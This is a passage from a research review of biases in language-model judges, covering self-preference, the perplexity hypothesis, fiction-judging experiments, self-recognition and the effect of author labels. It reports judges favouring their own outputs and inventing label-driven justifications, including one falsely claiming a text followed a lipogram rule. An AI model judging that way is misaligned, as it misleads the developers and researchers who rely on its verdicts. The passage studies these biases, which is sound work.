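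The risk is greatest when a developer uses its own model to compare that model's writing with a rival's. If the developer compares two versions of its own model, both belong to the judge's family, so much of the judge's preference for that family should cancel out. The exception is when one version was trained on more of the judge's writing. That version could then win because its writing is more like the judge's, even if readers see no improvement.

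## Do judges reward text because they find it easy to predict?

Judges tend to favor text they find easy to predict, but so do people, and no experiment has yet shown that predictability itself causes the judges' preference. In the most direct test on fiction, post-training made two model families write more predictable stories but did not noticeably strengthen their preference for such stories when they acted as judges. Tests on other kinds of text suggest that predictability partly explains why judges favor their own outputs and those of related models, though how much it explains is uncertain.

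### Where the idea comes from

The idea comes mainly from *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* by Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025). To explain how a judge could favor its own answers without recognizing them, they proposed that judges overrate any text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so the judge would end up favoring it.

They used 33,000 dialogues from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. Eight of the chatbots in the data also served as judges. To measure self-preference, the researchers compared each judge's verdicts with the voters':

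self-preference = agreement when voters preferred the judge's own answer − agreement when voters preferred the rival's answer

GPT-4 agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but 42.5% of the time when they preferred a rival's. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges, followed by those of Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B. Three judges agreed slightly more often when voters preferred the rival's answer.

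This measure doesn't compare a judge with other judges, so it differs from the own-model premium. GPT-4 would also score high on it if all the judges favored GPT-4's style.

Wataoka and colleagues calculated each answer's perplexity, which measures how hard it was for the judge to predict given the user's request. They sorted the pairs of answers into bins by the difference in perplexity, then compared how often the judge and the voters chose answer A in each bin. Suppose that when A is much easier for the judge to predict than B, voters choose A 60% of the time and the judge chooses it 75% of the time. Voters also seem to like the more predictable answers, so only the extra 15 points would count as a possible bias.

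The researchers could run this test on six of the eight judges. Four of them (the two Vicuna models, Koala and Oasst-Pythia) favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than voters did. So did several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models that the researchers added later.

Wataoka and colleagues then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. When the difference in perplexity between the two answers was the same, all the judges except Dolly and StableLM chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. All six judges also assigned lower perplexity to their own answers on average. They conclude that self-preference may be a side effect of a preference for familiar text.

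### Problems with the explanation

One judge, Oasst-Pythia, doesn't fit this account. It favored predictable answers more than voters did, and its own answers were more predictable to it than other answers were, so it should have favored its own. Instead, its self-preference score was slightly negative. Something else about its answers must have offset their predictability, so perplexity alone doesn't determine whether a judge favors itself.

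The test also leaves out GPT-4, which showed the strongest self-preference, because Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities from it or from GPT-3.5. In one pair where GPT-4 disagreed with the voter, a user had asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4's answer began by explaining that it could not see physical objects, while GPT-3.5's went straight to the list. GPT-4 preferred its own answer. The researchers suggest that advanced models may reward answers that follow the policies they have learned, which may well be right but is a different explanation from predictability.

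A judge's stronger preference for low perplexity could also have other causes. Later words in an answer are usually easier to predict because they have more context, so longer answers may have lower average perplexity. Many judges also favor longer answers, and the test did not control for length. Random variation in the human votes could also contribute. If predictable answers are often better, a judge that applies the voters' standards more consistently than individual voters do will seem to favor predictability more than the voters do.

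### Following two model families through training

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (September 2026) tests whether post-training could make a model both write more predictable fiction and reward predictable fiction when it acts as a judge. The researchers followed two open model families with 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the pretrained model through each step of post-training. Both families go through an imitation stage and then a preference stage, which uses ranked pairs of answers. OLMo-2 also has a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

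The model from each stage wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made. After dropping 11 empty outputs, the researchers had 1,389 stories. They measured each story's "surprise", the average negative log-probability per token in nats (the natural logarithm of perplexity).

This measure can be unreliable for short texts because a model predicts the first few words poorly. When the researchers scored stories without their prompts, a story consisting of the single word "Silence" scored 6.2 nats per token, about three times the average for the raw models' stories in the final analysis. They therefore put the writing prompt before every story and averaged only over the story's tokens.

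Each model also judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The two stories in a pair always came from different training stages. Raw models cannot reliably follow instructions, so the researchers did not ask for a written verdict. They ended the prompt just before the verdict and compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. They averaged the results over both orders and fitted this equation:

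probability of choosing story x over story y = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (difference in log length)

A negative b means the judge prefers the more predictable story. The next table shows how predictable each model's stories were to the other family's raw model, and how each model judged when asked which story was better. The last column is b times the average difference in surprise within a pair, with the sign reversed, so a positive number means the judge leans toward the more predictable story.

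| Family and stage | Surprise of its stories | Lean as a judge, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, raw | 1.915 nats | +2.3 |
| OLMo-2, imitation | 9.2% lower | +1.9 |
| OLMo-2, preference | 7.0% lower | +2.6 |
| OLMo-2, final | 7.7% lower | +2.8 |
| Zephyr, raw | 2.105 nats | −0.8 |
| Zephyr, imitation | 24.9% lower | −0.8 |
| Zephyr, preference | 24.0% lower | −2.5 |

The writing changed substantially, especially for Zephyr. Its surprise fell by 24.9%, which corresponds to a drop in perplexity from about 8.2 to 4.9. Nearly all of the change came at the imitation stage.

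As judges, the models hardly changed in the expected direction. The OLMo-2 judge's lean toward predictable stories grew by only about half a point from the raw model to the final one, and Zephyr's estimates moved toward the less predictable story. With only ten prompts, these estimates are imprecise, so the researchers also calculated an upper bound on the growth. It was at most 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for pairs with unusually large differences in predictability.

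The raw OLMo-2 judge's lean was only about two and a half points, so the data do not rule out that training roughly doubled it, but they make a large increase unlikely for these two families.

### What the test leaves open

The test measures whether post-training adds to a judge's preference for predictable text, but a judge could have acquired that preference earlier. Wataoka and colleagues point out that pretraining teaches a model to predict text, so text it still predicts badly may come from domains it understands poorly. The OLMo-2 results are consistent with an early origin, since the model already tended to favor predictable stories before post-training.

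Even the OLMo-2 judges may not have been responding to predictability. Stories from later training stages were generally easier to predict, but they also differed from earlier ones in other ways. When the researchers controlled for training stage in the longer stories, the trained OLMo-2 judges' estimated preference for predictable stories nearly vanished or reversed. The researchers therefore don't claim that the judges favor either predictable or unpredictable stories.

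The judges also never read stories from their own model families, where a preference for familiar text should be easiest to find. The researchers compared how predictable each story was to its family's fully trained model and to the family's raw model. In OLMo-2, the raw model's stories were 0.43 nats per token less predictable to the trained model than to the raw model, while the preference-stage stories were 0.57 nats per token more predictable. Zephyr showed the same pattern, and within each family the stages ranked in the same order on all ten prompts.

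Some of this familiarity was specific to the model family. The later stories also scored as familiar under a trained model from the other family, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.80 across stories, presumably because chatbots share a general style. After the researchers subtracted the other family's scores, 0.69 of the 1.02 nats separating the least and most familiar stages remained for OLMo-2, and 0.26 of 0.57 for Zephyr. These figures overstate the effect somewhat, because the models at both ends of the comparison were partly scoring their own stories. But the scoring models did not write the stories from OLMo-2's two middle stages, and those stories still became more familiar from one stage to the next.

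This supports half of Wataoka and colleagues' hypothesis, that models can predict text from related models especially easily. The other half, that judges reward such text because it is easy to predict, has not been tested on fiction.

The models were also far smaller than today's leading judges. The researchers cut stories off at 220 tokens, so some ended mid-sentence, which could have affected the verdicts on longer stories. When one story answered the wrong prompt, the judges preferred the story that fitted the prompt only 50% to 70% of the time.

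### When "creative" stops working

The same experiment revealed a more serious problem. Before measuring the judges' preferences, the researchers tested whether each judge could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. Each judge compared 60 pairs and had to prefer the real story in at least 80% of them to pass. The table shows how often each one did.

| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
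|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, raw | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, imitation | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2, preference | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2, final | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, raw | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, imitation | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, preference | 40% | 98% |

Every trained judge failed when asked about creativity, and every judge passed when asked which story was better. Most of the failures came from position bias, as the judges usually chose whichever text was labeled A. Zephyr's imitation-stage model instead chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. It put almost all its probability on the two possible answers, so it was not simply failing to give a verdict.

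The researchers suspect that this judge took "creative" to mean "unusual", whether or not the text made sense. A story's words in random order are very hard to predict, so this judge showed the opposite of a preference for predictability.

Because of a coding error, the "better" question in the original experiment read "The more better response is Response". The researchers repeated the check with correct grammar on the two imitation-stage judges, and both passed again, at 95% and 97%. With the word "creative", the check still failed when the question was in each model's usual chat format, so the word itself seems to be the problem.

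On real stories, the judges' answers about creativity still varied with the text, but not always sensibly. Zephyr's imitation-stage judge preferred a story about a silver pitcher to one that repeated its prompt and then broke off. But it also strongly preferred a story that ended with a stray "Word count: 153" to a similar one without it. The judges' preferences about creativity did not support the predictability hypothesis either. After training, OLMo-2's preference for predictable stories was weaker, and Zephyr's preference for less predictable ones was stronger.

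Training did strengthen some other tendencies. When judging creativity, both model families came to favor longer stories more strongly, and both finished training with a stronger position bias than the raw models had. In judgments of which story was better, training strengthened Zephyr's preference for longer stories and OLMo-2's preference for shorter ones.

### Trying to make good stories less predictable

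A cleaner test would compare stories written by one model at one stage of training, equal in quality and length but different in predictability. The two researchers tried three methods of creating such pairs with the fully trained Zephyr model. They kept only finished stories of at least 100 words and planned to use the pairs only if the less predictable stories were coherent enough. To check this, they scored a sample of the pairs for coherence from 1 to 5 without knowing which story in each pair was less predictable.

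- **Asking for an improbable story.** The instruction to write something with a probability under 10% did not work. Only 11 of 29 stories were less predictable than their partners. The model tended to write about apocalypses, last calls and hidden rooms, which may be what another language model expects from a dramatic story.
- **Raising the temperature.** Temperature controls how often a model picks unlikely words. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.3 increased surprise by an average of 0.77 nats per token, but the four higher-temperature stories in the sample scored 2, 3, 4 and 4, while their partners all scored 5. The story that scored 3 was actually more predictable than its partner. In the lowest-scoring story, a map shows a river that the story then describes as missing from the map.
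- **Choosing naturally different stories.** Ordinary stories from the same prompt differed by 0.18 nats in the selected pairs. In the four pairs with the widest gaps, the less predictable stories scored 4.5, 1, 2 and 4, and their partners 2, 3.5, 4 and 3.

In these eight pairs, the raters preferred the more predictable story six times and found it more creative six times. Neither method that made stories less predictable met the quality standard, so the researchers never showed the pairs to a judge.

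Eight pairs scored by two authors can't establish how predictability and quality are related in general. But the failure exposes a weakness in the evidence that judges unfairly reward predictable text. If some unpredictable stories are incoherent, a good judge should mark them down. To show bias, researchers would need unpredictable stories that readers independently rate as good.

Perplexity also seems a poor way to find incoherence within a story. Before measuring how surprising each sentence was, the researchers marked seven that broke the logic of three stories. Only one of them was in the most surprising quarter of its story's sentences. The most surprising sentences included story openings and odd but legitimate images, such as "a deep blue river with no name".

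### Predictability in the Reddit stories

In the Reddit story study by Tutone and colleagues, the scores of a larger judge, Llama 3.3 70B, correlated negatively with perplexity for all eleven qualities across all 200 stories. The correlations were weak for surprise and overall creativity, and moderate for novelty and originality. It is strange that a judge would rate text as less original when it is harder to predict, though an original plot can be told in very predictable sentences.

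The overall correlations combine differences between human and machine stories with differences within each group. The judge gave machine stories higher scores. If those stories were also easier to predict, perplexity would correlate with the scores even if it had no effect on them and the judge favored machine stories for another reason. Among the machine stories alone, the correlation between perplexity and score was very weakly positive, which suggests that the difference between the two groups accounts for much of the overall correlations.

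However, the judge gave all or nearly all of the machine stories top marks on most qualities, so their scores varied too little to show much correlation with perplexity. Among the human stories, whose scores varied more, higher perplexity tended to go with lower scores. The difference between human and machine stories is therefore unlikely to fully explain the link between perplexity and scores.

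Readers also gave slightly lower ratings to less predictable stories. Across all the stories, the strongest correlations between their ratings and perplexity were −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration. Among the human-written stories, the strongest were for fluency and effectiveness, so readers may have found the less predictable stories less polished. That could also justify some of the judge's preference for predictable text.

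The paper is also inconsistent about which model calculated perplexity. According to the results section, it was the judge itself, but the methods section lists the raw version of Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model without post-training. This matters because the hypothesis is about text that is predictable to the judge. A raw model and its post-trained relative can differ by half a nat per token on the same story, as the OLMo-2 results show, and the direction depends on who wrote the story. If the smaller model calculated the perplexities, the correlations show only that the judge favored text that was predictable to a related model. Tutone and colleagues have published their code, so it should be possible to check which model they used.

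### Comparing texts with similar perplexity

If predictability fully explains self-preference, a judge should treat its own text and other models' text alike when both are equally predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests this on code, medical answers and simple writing instructions such as "no commas". The judge decides whether an output meets a specific requirement. For code and the writing instructions, a program also checks the output, so the judge's mistakes are easy to identify.

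The measure is again the rate at which a judge wrongly credits its own outputs, divided by the rate for unrelated models' outputs. The researchers sorted all outputs into quarters by how predictable they were to each judge and calculated this ratio within each quarter. They could do this for nine open-weight judges. The table shows the combined ratios for the most predictable quarter.

| Task | Ratio | 95% interval |
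|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.48 | 1.10 to 2.61 |
| Medical answers | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.06 |
| Writing instructions | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.03 |

In the most predictable quarter, self-preference clearly remained for code, but it was tiny for medical answers and absent for writing instructions. The other quarters are uninformative because the judges' own outputs rarely fell into them.

The medical result is weaker evidence against the perplexity hypothesis than it may seem. Before any matching, the nine judges' individual ratios average 0.99, so as a group they showed almost no self-preference for perplexity to explain. GPT-5 had a much higher ratio, but the researchers could not measure its perplexity.

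For code, the nine ratios average 1.79 before matching, compared with 1.48 after. Perplexity may not explain this drop, because the paper may have combined the judges differently, and one judge's ratio of 5.97 strongly affects the average. Sorting into quarters also matches perplexity only roughly. Within the most predictable quarter, a judge's own outputs could still be easier for it to predict than the others.

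In the study, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own code had failed, compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models' code, a ratio of about 20. The researchers tested several other explanations, including that a strong model's mistakes may be subtle and therefore hard for any judge to spot. To test this one, they compared outputs that the judges as a whole found about equally hard to assess. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups. In the easiest group, GPT-5 made no mistakes about its own code.

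When they looked only at tests that both GPT-5's code and a rival's had failed, the ratio was still between 5 and 12, depending on the rival. This doesn't rule out that GPT-5 wrote faulty code because it misread the problem, then misread it again when judging the code. That error would be specific to GPT-5, but it wouldn't be a preference for its own style or for predictable text.

For medical answers, the researchers compared each judge's errors about its own answers only with its errors about answers from models of similar quality. GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.54 to 1.38, and the largest Qwen model's fell from 1.12 to 0.95. Claude Haiku's rose from 0.90 to 1.13. Differences in quality had therefore exaggerated self-preference for some judges and hidden it for others.

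Length mattered more than perplexity, at least for code. For code, the ratio for all twelve judges rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own outputs to 5.32 for the longest. For medical answers, it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10. The increase for code doesn't necessarily show a preference for length, because longer code may give a judge more opportunities to repeat its own mistakes.

More reasoning did not reduce the judge's self-preference. On the writing instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 0.98 in its default setting and 1.55 to 1.63 at three levels of reasoning effort. The intervals overlap, so reasoning may not have increased self-preference either. But if self-preference were just an immediate reaction to predictable text, one might expect it to shrink when the judge reasons before giving a verdict.

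### A preference for English

Perplexity also explains only part of judges' preference for English. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to multiple-choice questions, with one answer in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. When the question was in English, most judges leaned toward the English answer, although they were instructed to ignore language. Models usually learn from more English text than text in other languages, so the preference could simply reflect English's lower perplexity.

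An answer can have high perplexity merely because its wording is unusual for the judge. To control for this, the researchers first had the judge answer each question in its own words. GPT-4.1 then inserted the test answers into the judge's usual phrasing, and the researchers measured perplexity only on the inserted part.

They found correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference for an answer and its perplexity relative to the other answer. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation that perplexity could account for, which is 9% to 16%. Zhou and colleagues then compared two statistical models of the judge's preference:

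preference = constant + slope × difference in log perplexity

preference = constant + slope × difference in log perplexity + effect of the language

Adding the language improved the predictions, especially for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba, but much less for Chinese. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was also more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

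This is not conclusive, because the perplexity measurements contain errors. If GPT-4.1 did not reproduce the judge's phrasing well, the analysis would understate how much perplexity explains and overstate how much language does. Perplexity per token may also mean different things in different languages, since models often split words from less common languages into more pieces. Comparisons of human and machine text have a similar problem. If authorship still predicts a judge's verdict after controlling for perplexity, the cause could be another feature of the text or an inaccurate measure of how predictable the text is to the judge.

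### How much could predictability explain?

Estimates of how much predictability explains the own-model and family premiums vary widely. In Wataoka and colleagues' test, perplexity could account for most of the difference in how four of six older chat models treated their own text and other text. In Awuni and colleagues' four-family experiment, controlling for predictability removed more than half of the same-family coefficient. Neither control separates the effect of predictability from that of style or quality, so both estimates are more likely to be too high than too low if predictable text also tends to be better written or to have a style that judges like. For code, self-preference remained after the rough match on perplexity.

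The effect of predictability on machine-text preference could be much smaller. When trained judges in the fiction experiment were asked which story was better, OLMo-2's final model had the strongest estimated preference for predictable stories, at 6.9 percentage points per nat. Zephyr's stories became 0.52 nats more predictable at the imitation stage. If two otherwise equal stories differed by 0.52 nats, a judge with OLMo-2's preference would choose the more predictable one about 54% of the time.

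Predictability alone would lead the same judge to choose a machine story over a human one 70% of the time only if the stories differed by 2.9 nats per token, which would give one about 18 times the perplexity of the other. That seems too large a gap for two competent stories. But the estimate is uncertain. At the strongest preference within its 95% interval, 18 points per nat, a threefold difference in perplexity would be enough, which is more plausible for a human and a machine story. Larger judges could also be more sensitive to predictability than a 7-billion-parameter model.

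Testing judges on human-written stories may work better than trying to make a model write improbable ones. Researchers could pair human-written stories that readers rate equally highly but that differ in perplexity, then see which ones large judges prefer. They could do the same with machine-written stories, including some from each judge's own model family. If judges chose the more predictable stories, that would be much stronger evidence of a bias than the existing correlations.

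## Do judges respond to a familiar style or to knowing who wrote the text?

When judges aren't told who wrote a text, they probably respond more to its style than to an author they recognize. Models are poor at identifying their own writing, and judges usually score a passage lower when a label attributes it to a machine. But judges give higher scores to work they are told is their own, and no experiment on stories has cleanly separated the effect of style from that of recognition.

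Changing the author label while keeping every word the same should change a judge's verdict if the judge favors a particular author, but not if it responds only to style. If it responds to style, rewording the text should change the verdict.

### Rewriting answers in one style

*Beyond the Surface* reports what happens when the wording changes. Each judge chose between its own answer and another model's answer to a general chat prompt. The researchers compared its choices with those of a reference panel (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3):

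self-preference = judge's win rate for its own answers − panel's win rate for the same answers

They also had people judge 100 pairs, and the panel agreed with them on 74.

DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote both answers in every pair in the same style, either "attractive" or "humorous". The researchers removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel for this test. The table shows their example results in percentage points.

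| Judge | New style | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, raw | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, raw | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, post-trained | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, post-trained | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 | 30% |

The changes for the two large models are tiny, though they look impressive as percentages. A drop of 0.8 points is four prompts out of 500. Removing DeepSeek from the panel raised the larger Llama model's score from 0.4 to 3.3, which is more than the rewriting lowered it.

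The small models' scores changed more, but those scores may not measure favoritism. Each small model competed against a larger one from its own family, which usually wrote better answers. If the panel gives the small model 31.3% of the wins, and the small model guesses when it judges, it will choose its own answer half the time and its self-preference score will be 18.7 points. If DeepSeek's rewriting then improves the weaker answers enough for the panel to give them 42.8% of the wins, the score will fall to 7.2 points even though the judge is still guessing.

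The researchers also trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same collection of chat dialogues. The resulting models had self-preference scores of 2.1 and 1.1, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions their developers had post-trained on different data. This fits the idea that training on the same data gives models similar preferences. But the shared training may also have made the models' answers more alike, leaving each judge less to choose between.

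Rewriting an answer removes clues to its author along with its style, so even a large reduction in favoritism would not rule out recognition as a cause. Li and colleagues' experiments separate style from recognition better, because judges favored models trained on the judges' own writing even though they could not identify those models' answers.

### Can models recognize their own writing?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) makes the main case that judges favor their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarized 1,000 articles from each of two news collections, CNN/Daily Mail and XSUM, which also supplied human summaries. The models then saw pairs of summaries and judged, in separate prompts, which one they had written and which one was better. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from the others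 with 73.5% accuracy.

The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. Training on 500 articles raised their accuracy above 90%. Across the trained models, self-preference increased roughly linearly with self-recognition.

Panickssery and colleagues considered whether the training had improved the models' writing, which would justify the stronger preference. It apparently had not, since judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries. The researchers also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and these models showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference.

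That pattern is consistent with recognition causing self-preference, but the researchers say it isn't proof. The training and the quality test both showed the model two summaries and asked for a "1" or a "2". A model that learns to choose its own summary in this format might keep doing so when asked about quality, without using recognition to assess quality.

A judge could also do well at recognizing its own text by choosing whichever text it thinks is better. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), Davidson, Surkov and colleagues found this pattern among ten models. Each model wrote "security questions" whose answers were meant to help it identify itself. All ten models answered a sample of the questions, and the researchers removed answers that named a model or its developer. Each model then tried to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

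Davidson and colleagues asked models to pick out their own answers from those of other models. Some models did very well on particular questions, but none recognized itself consistently. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time. Weaker models generally attributed stronger models' answers to themselves. The overall pattern was much the same when the researchers instead asked the models which answer they preferred.

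This could explain much of the summary result too. GPT-4, the strongest of the three models, was the best at recognizing its own summaries. Llama 2, the weakest, could distinguish its summaries from human ones but not from the GPT models' summaries. All three models preferred their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was human-written. A model that identifies whichever summary it prefers as its own would produce all of these results.

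Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, gave ten newer models a harder test in which they saw one text at a time. The texts were about 100 or 500 words long and included creative writing, essays and technical explanations. When the models had to pick the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They picked a GPT or Claude model in 94% to 98% of their answers, although GPT and Claude models had written only 40% of the texts.

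The models also did badly when asked only whether they had written a text themselves. Answering "no" every time would have been right 90% of the time, but the models' accuracy averaged 82% on the shorter texts and 72% on the longer ones. Their explanations often associated good writing with GPT and Claude. In one explanation, GPT-5 ruled itself out as the author on the grounds that it had not been released yet.

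*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) reports that stronger models tend to recognize their own text better, partly because models identify text they consider good as their own. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports that self-preference on code was stronger for outputs that judges identified as their own, but the judges may have identified them that way because they already considered them good.

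### Labels on Queneau's exercises

Labels tell the judge who supposedly wrote each text, which avoids the problem of poor recognition. Haverals and Martin used them in two experiments on Queneau's *Exercises in Style*. The experiments covered 30 styles, including a sonnet, science fiction and Cockney dialect, and used Barbara Wright's translation as the human text. For the first experiment, GPT-4 followed a short instruction to rewrite the book's plain opening version of the story in each style.

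Then 556 people and 13 models chose which version, Queneau's or GPT-4's, better matched the style. The versions had either no author labels, correct labels or swapped labels. Each person saw five styles under only one of these conditions, and the unlabeled test never mentioned AI.

The second experiment used the 14 models that served as both writers and judges. They judged every machine version under all three conditions, making 17,596 valid choices. The table shows how often people and models chose the machine text. The label effect is the difference between the last two percentages.

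| Who judged | Blind | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people (GPT-4's texts) | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models (GPT-4's texts) | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 models (all 14 models' texts) | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

Without labels, people and models chose the machine text about half the time. Labels made both more likely to choose whichever text was labeled human-written, and the effect was much larger for the models. In the first experiment, labels affected each of the 13 models more than they affected people on average.

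The original labels were not evenly matched, since one named Queneau, a celebrated author, and the other described a text as "AI-generated". But the models behaved similarly with the labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and with "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI", so Queneau's reputation can't be the main cause.

The experiment can't separate a penalty for machine authorship from a bonus for human authorship, because every labeled pair had one text of each kind. Even in the blind comparisons, some models may have recognized Wright's translation from their training data, because *Exercises in Style* is a well-known book. If they favored it for that reason, the blind results would understate their preference for the machine versions.

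### Reasons that change with the label

The models also had to explain their choices, and their explanations changed with the labels. Queneau's science fiction version has a flying saucer, a Martian and invented alien words, while GPT-4's mostly moves the bus journey into space. With the correct labels, GPT-4o Mini praised Queneau's "imaginative setting and creative use of extraterrestrial elements". With the labels swapped, it criticized the same passage as too absurd and less grounded in science fiction. It still called the passage "creative and humorous", but chose the other one.

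A label could outweigh even a rule that anyone can check. One exercise is a lipogram, here a text without the letter "e". Wright's translation follows the rule, but GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version in 29% of trials with the correct labels and in 64% with the labels swapped. GPT-4o Mini even wrote that GPT-4's version had left out the letter. The people who judged this exercise chose GPT-4's version less often when it was labeled as human, though only about 30 people saw each set of labels.

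In the second experiment, swapping the labels changed the judge's choice in 32.5% of 5,846 paired comparisons. Some of these changes were probably random, since the models did not always repeat a choice when nothing had changed, but random changes should go in both directions about equally often. The overall shift of 25.8 points means that roughly 29% of choices moved toward the text with the human label and only about 3% moved away from it.

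Haverals and Martin used three other language models to code the explanations. When both explanations in a pair discussed whether the texts followed the rules of the style, the argument switched sides in 30% of cases. Arguments about clarity switched sides in only 9%. The researchers caution that the judges wrote their explanations after choosing, so they may be justifications rather than the actual reasons.

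### What labels suggest about blind judging

Judges rate a story lower when it is labeled as machine-written, so they are unlikely to prefer machine text because a machine wrote it. If a judge recognized an unlabeled story as machine-written and reacted as it does to the label, it would rate that story lower too, and any remaining preference for the story would be despite its origin.

Ismayilzada and colleagues' study of five-sentence stories fits this account. The model judges strongly favored the machine-written stories, even though they could usually tell which stories a machine had written.

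But a judge may respond differently to a label than to its own guess about who wrote the text. Haverals and Martin suggest that training on human preferences has taught models to defer to people, and that their training text often criticizes AI writing. A label that mentions AI could trigger these associations in cases where a vague resemblance to machine prose would not. The experiments did not test what causes the label effect.

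The penalty for machine authorship also appears when judges rate one text at a time. For *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026) had ChatGPT write three children's stories in Italian in the style of Roald Dahl. Four models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B) then rated each story on a questionnaire after being told that its author was a human, an AI or a human working with an AI. Each model completed the questionnaire 100 times for every story and label, for 3,600 responses in total.

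The next table shows some of the average ratings. The first three questions used a 7-point scale and the last two a 5-point scale.

| Question | Human label | Human and AI label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful | 5.34 | 5.25 | 4.92 |
| Exciting | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.55 |
| Boring | 1.17 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| Could win a literary prize | 3.09 | 2.71 | 2.35 |
| Should be taught in schools | 4.21 | 3.90 | 3.64 |

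Stories with the AI label received the worst ratings on all five questions. The answers about prizes and schools are not necessarily biased, because a judge could reasonably expect juries and teachers to care whether a person wrote the story. The ratings for beauty and excitement are harder to justify, since the words were identical. Answers to questions about specific content, such as whether the story contained violence, differed little between the labels.

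The 3,600 questionnaires are repeated answers from four models about only three stories, so the averages are less certain than the number of questionnaires implies. They can't show how much the label effect would vary with other stories. There was no unlabeled condition, so the results don't show whether the AI label lowered the ratings or the human label raised them. Still, the effect is in the same direction as in the Queneau experiments, and the ratings under the human-and-AI label suggest that judges rate machine writing less harshly when they are told a person was involved.

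### "Your own" and "another language model"

A judge might penalize machine writing in general but not its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* tests this with material that has no individual prose style. Each of ten models repeatedly chose 20 sentences for a story from the same prewritten list of 200, which covered events, characters, settings and style. The models then scored these selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence. The judges included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

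A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. But the judges' blind scores showed no clear self-preference after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. Judges scored their own selections an average of 0.18 points higher, but this difference fell to 0.003 points without two judges that gave nearly every selection similar scores. There was also no significant average difference in a statistical model that included all ten judges and allowed the difference to vary between them.

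The researchers then matched selections that each judge had scored about equally and labeled each one either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", whether or not that was true. The table shows the average scores.

| Who actually made the selection | "Your own" label | "Another model" label |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

All ten judges scored text higher when it was labeled "your own" than when it was labeled "another model", by about 0.43 points on average. Who actually wrote the text made almost no difference. Compared with blind scores, the "your own" label raised the average by about 0.15 points and the "another model" label lowered it by about 0.28, so roughly two-thirds of the gap came from marking down work labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labeled as its own but barely changed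 them for work labeled as another model's, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labeled as another model's but barely changed them for work labeled as its own.

In a follow-up on research proposals, the label "your own" also affected scores. It raised scores for novelty and excitement by 0.2 points or slightly more on a 10-point scale, but lowered scores for feasibility by 0.12.

Given these results, the Queneau experiments can't rule out that self-recognition contributes to the own-model premium. Even if judges dislike machine authorship in general, a judge that correctly recognized its own story might still give it extra credit. The size of this effect would depend on how often judges recognize their own stories, which seems to be rarely when they see a single text.

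But labels do not always increase self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, telling judges which model had written each medical answer slightly weakened their self-preference, by 0.094 rank positions on average. In the summary study by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever XSUM summary was labeled as their own, but Llama 2 showed no clear effect. None of the models showed a clear effect on the CNN/Daily Mail summaries.

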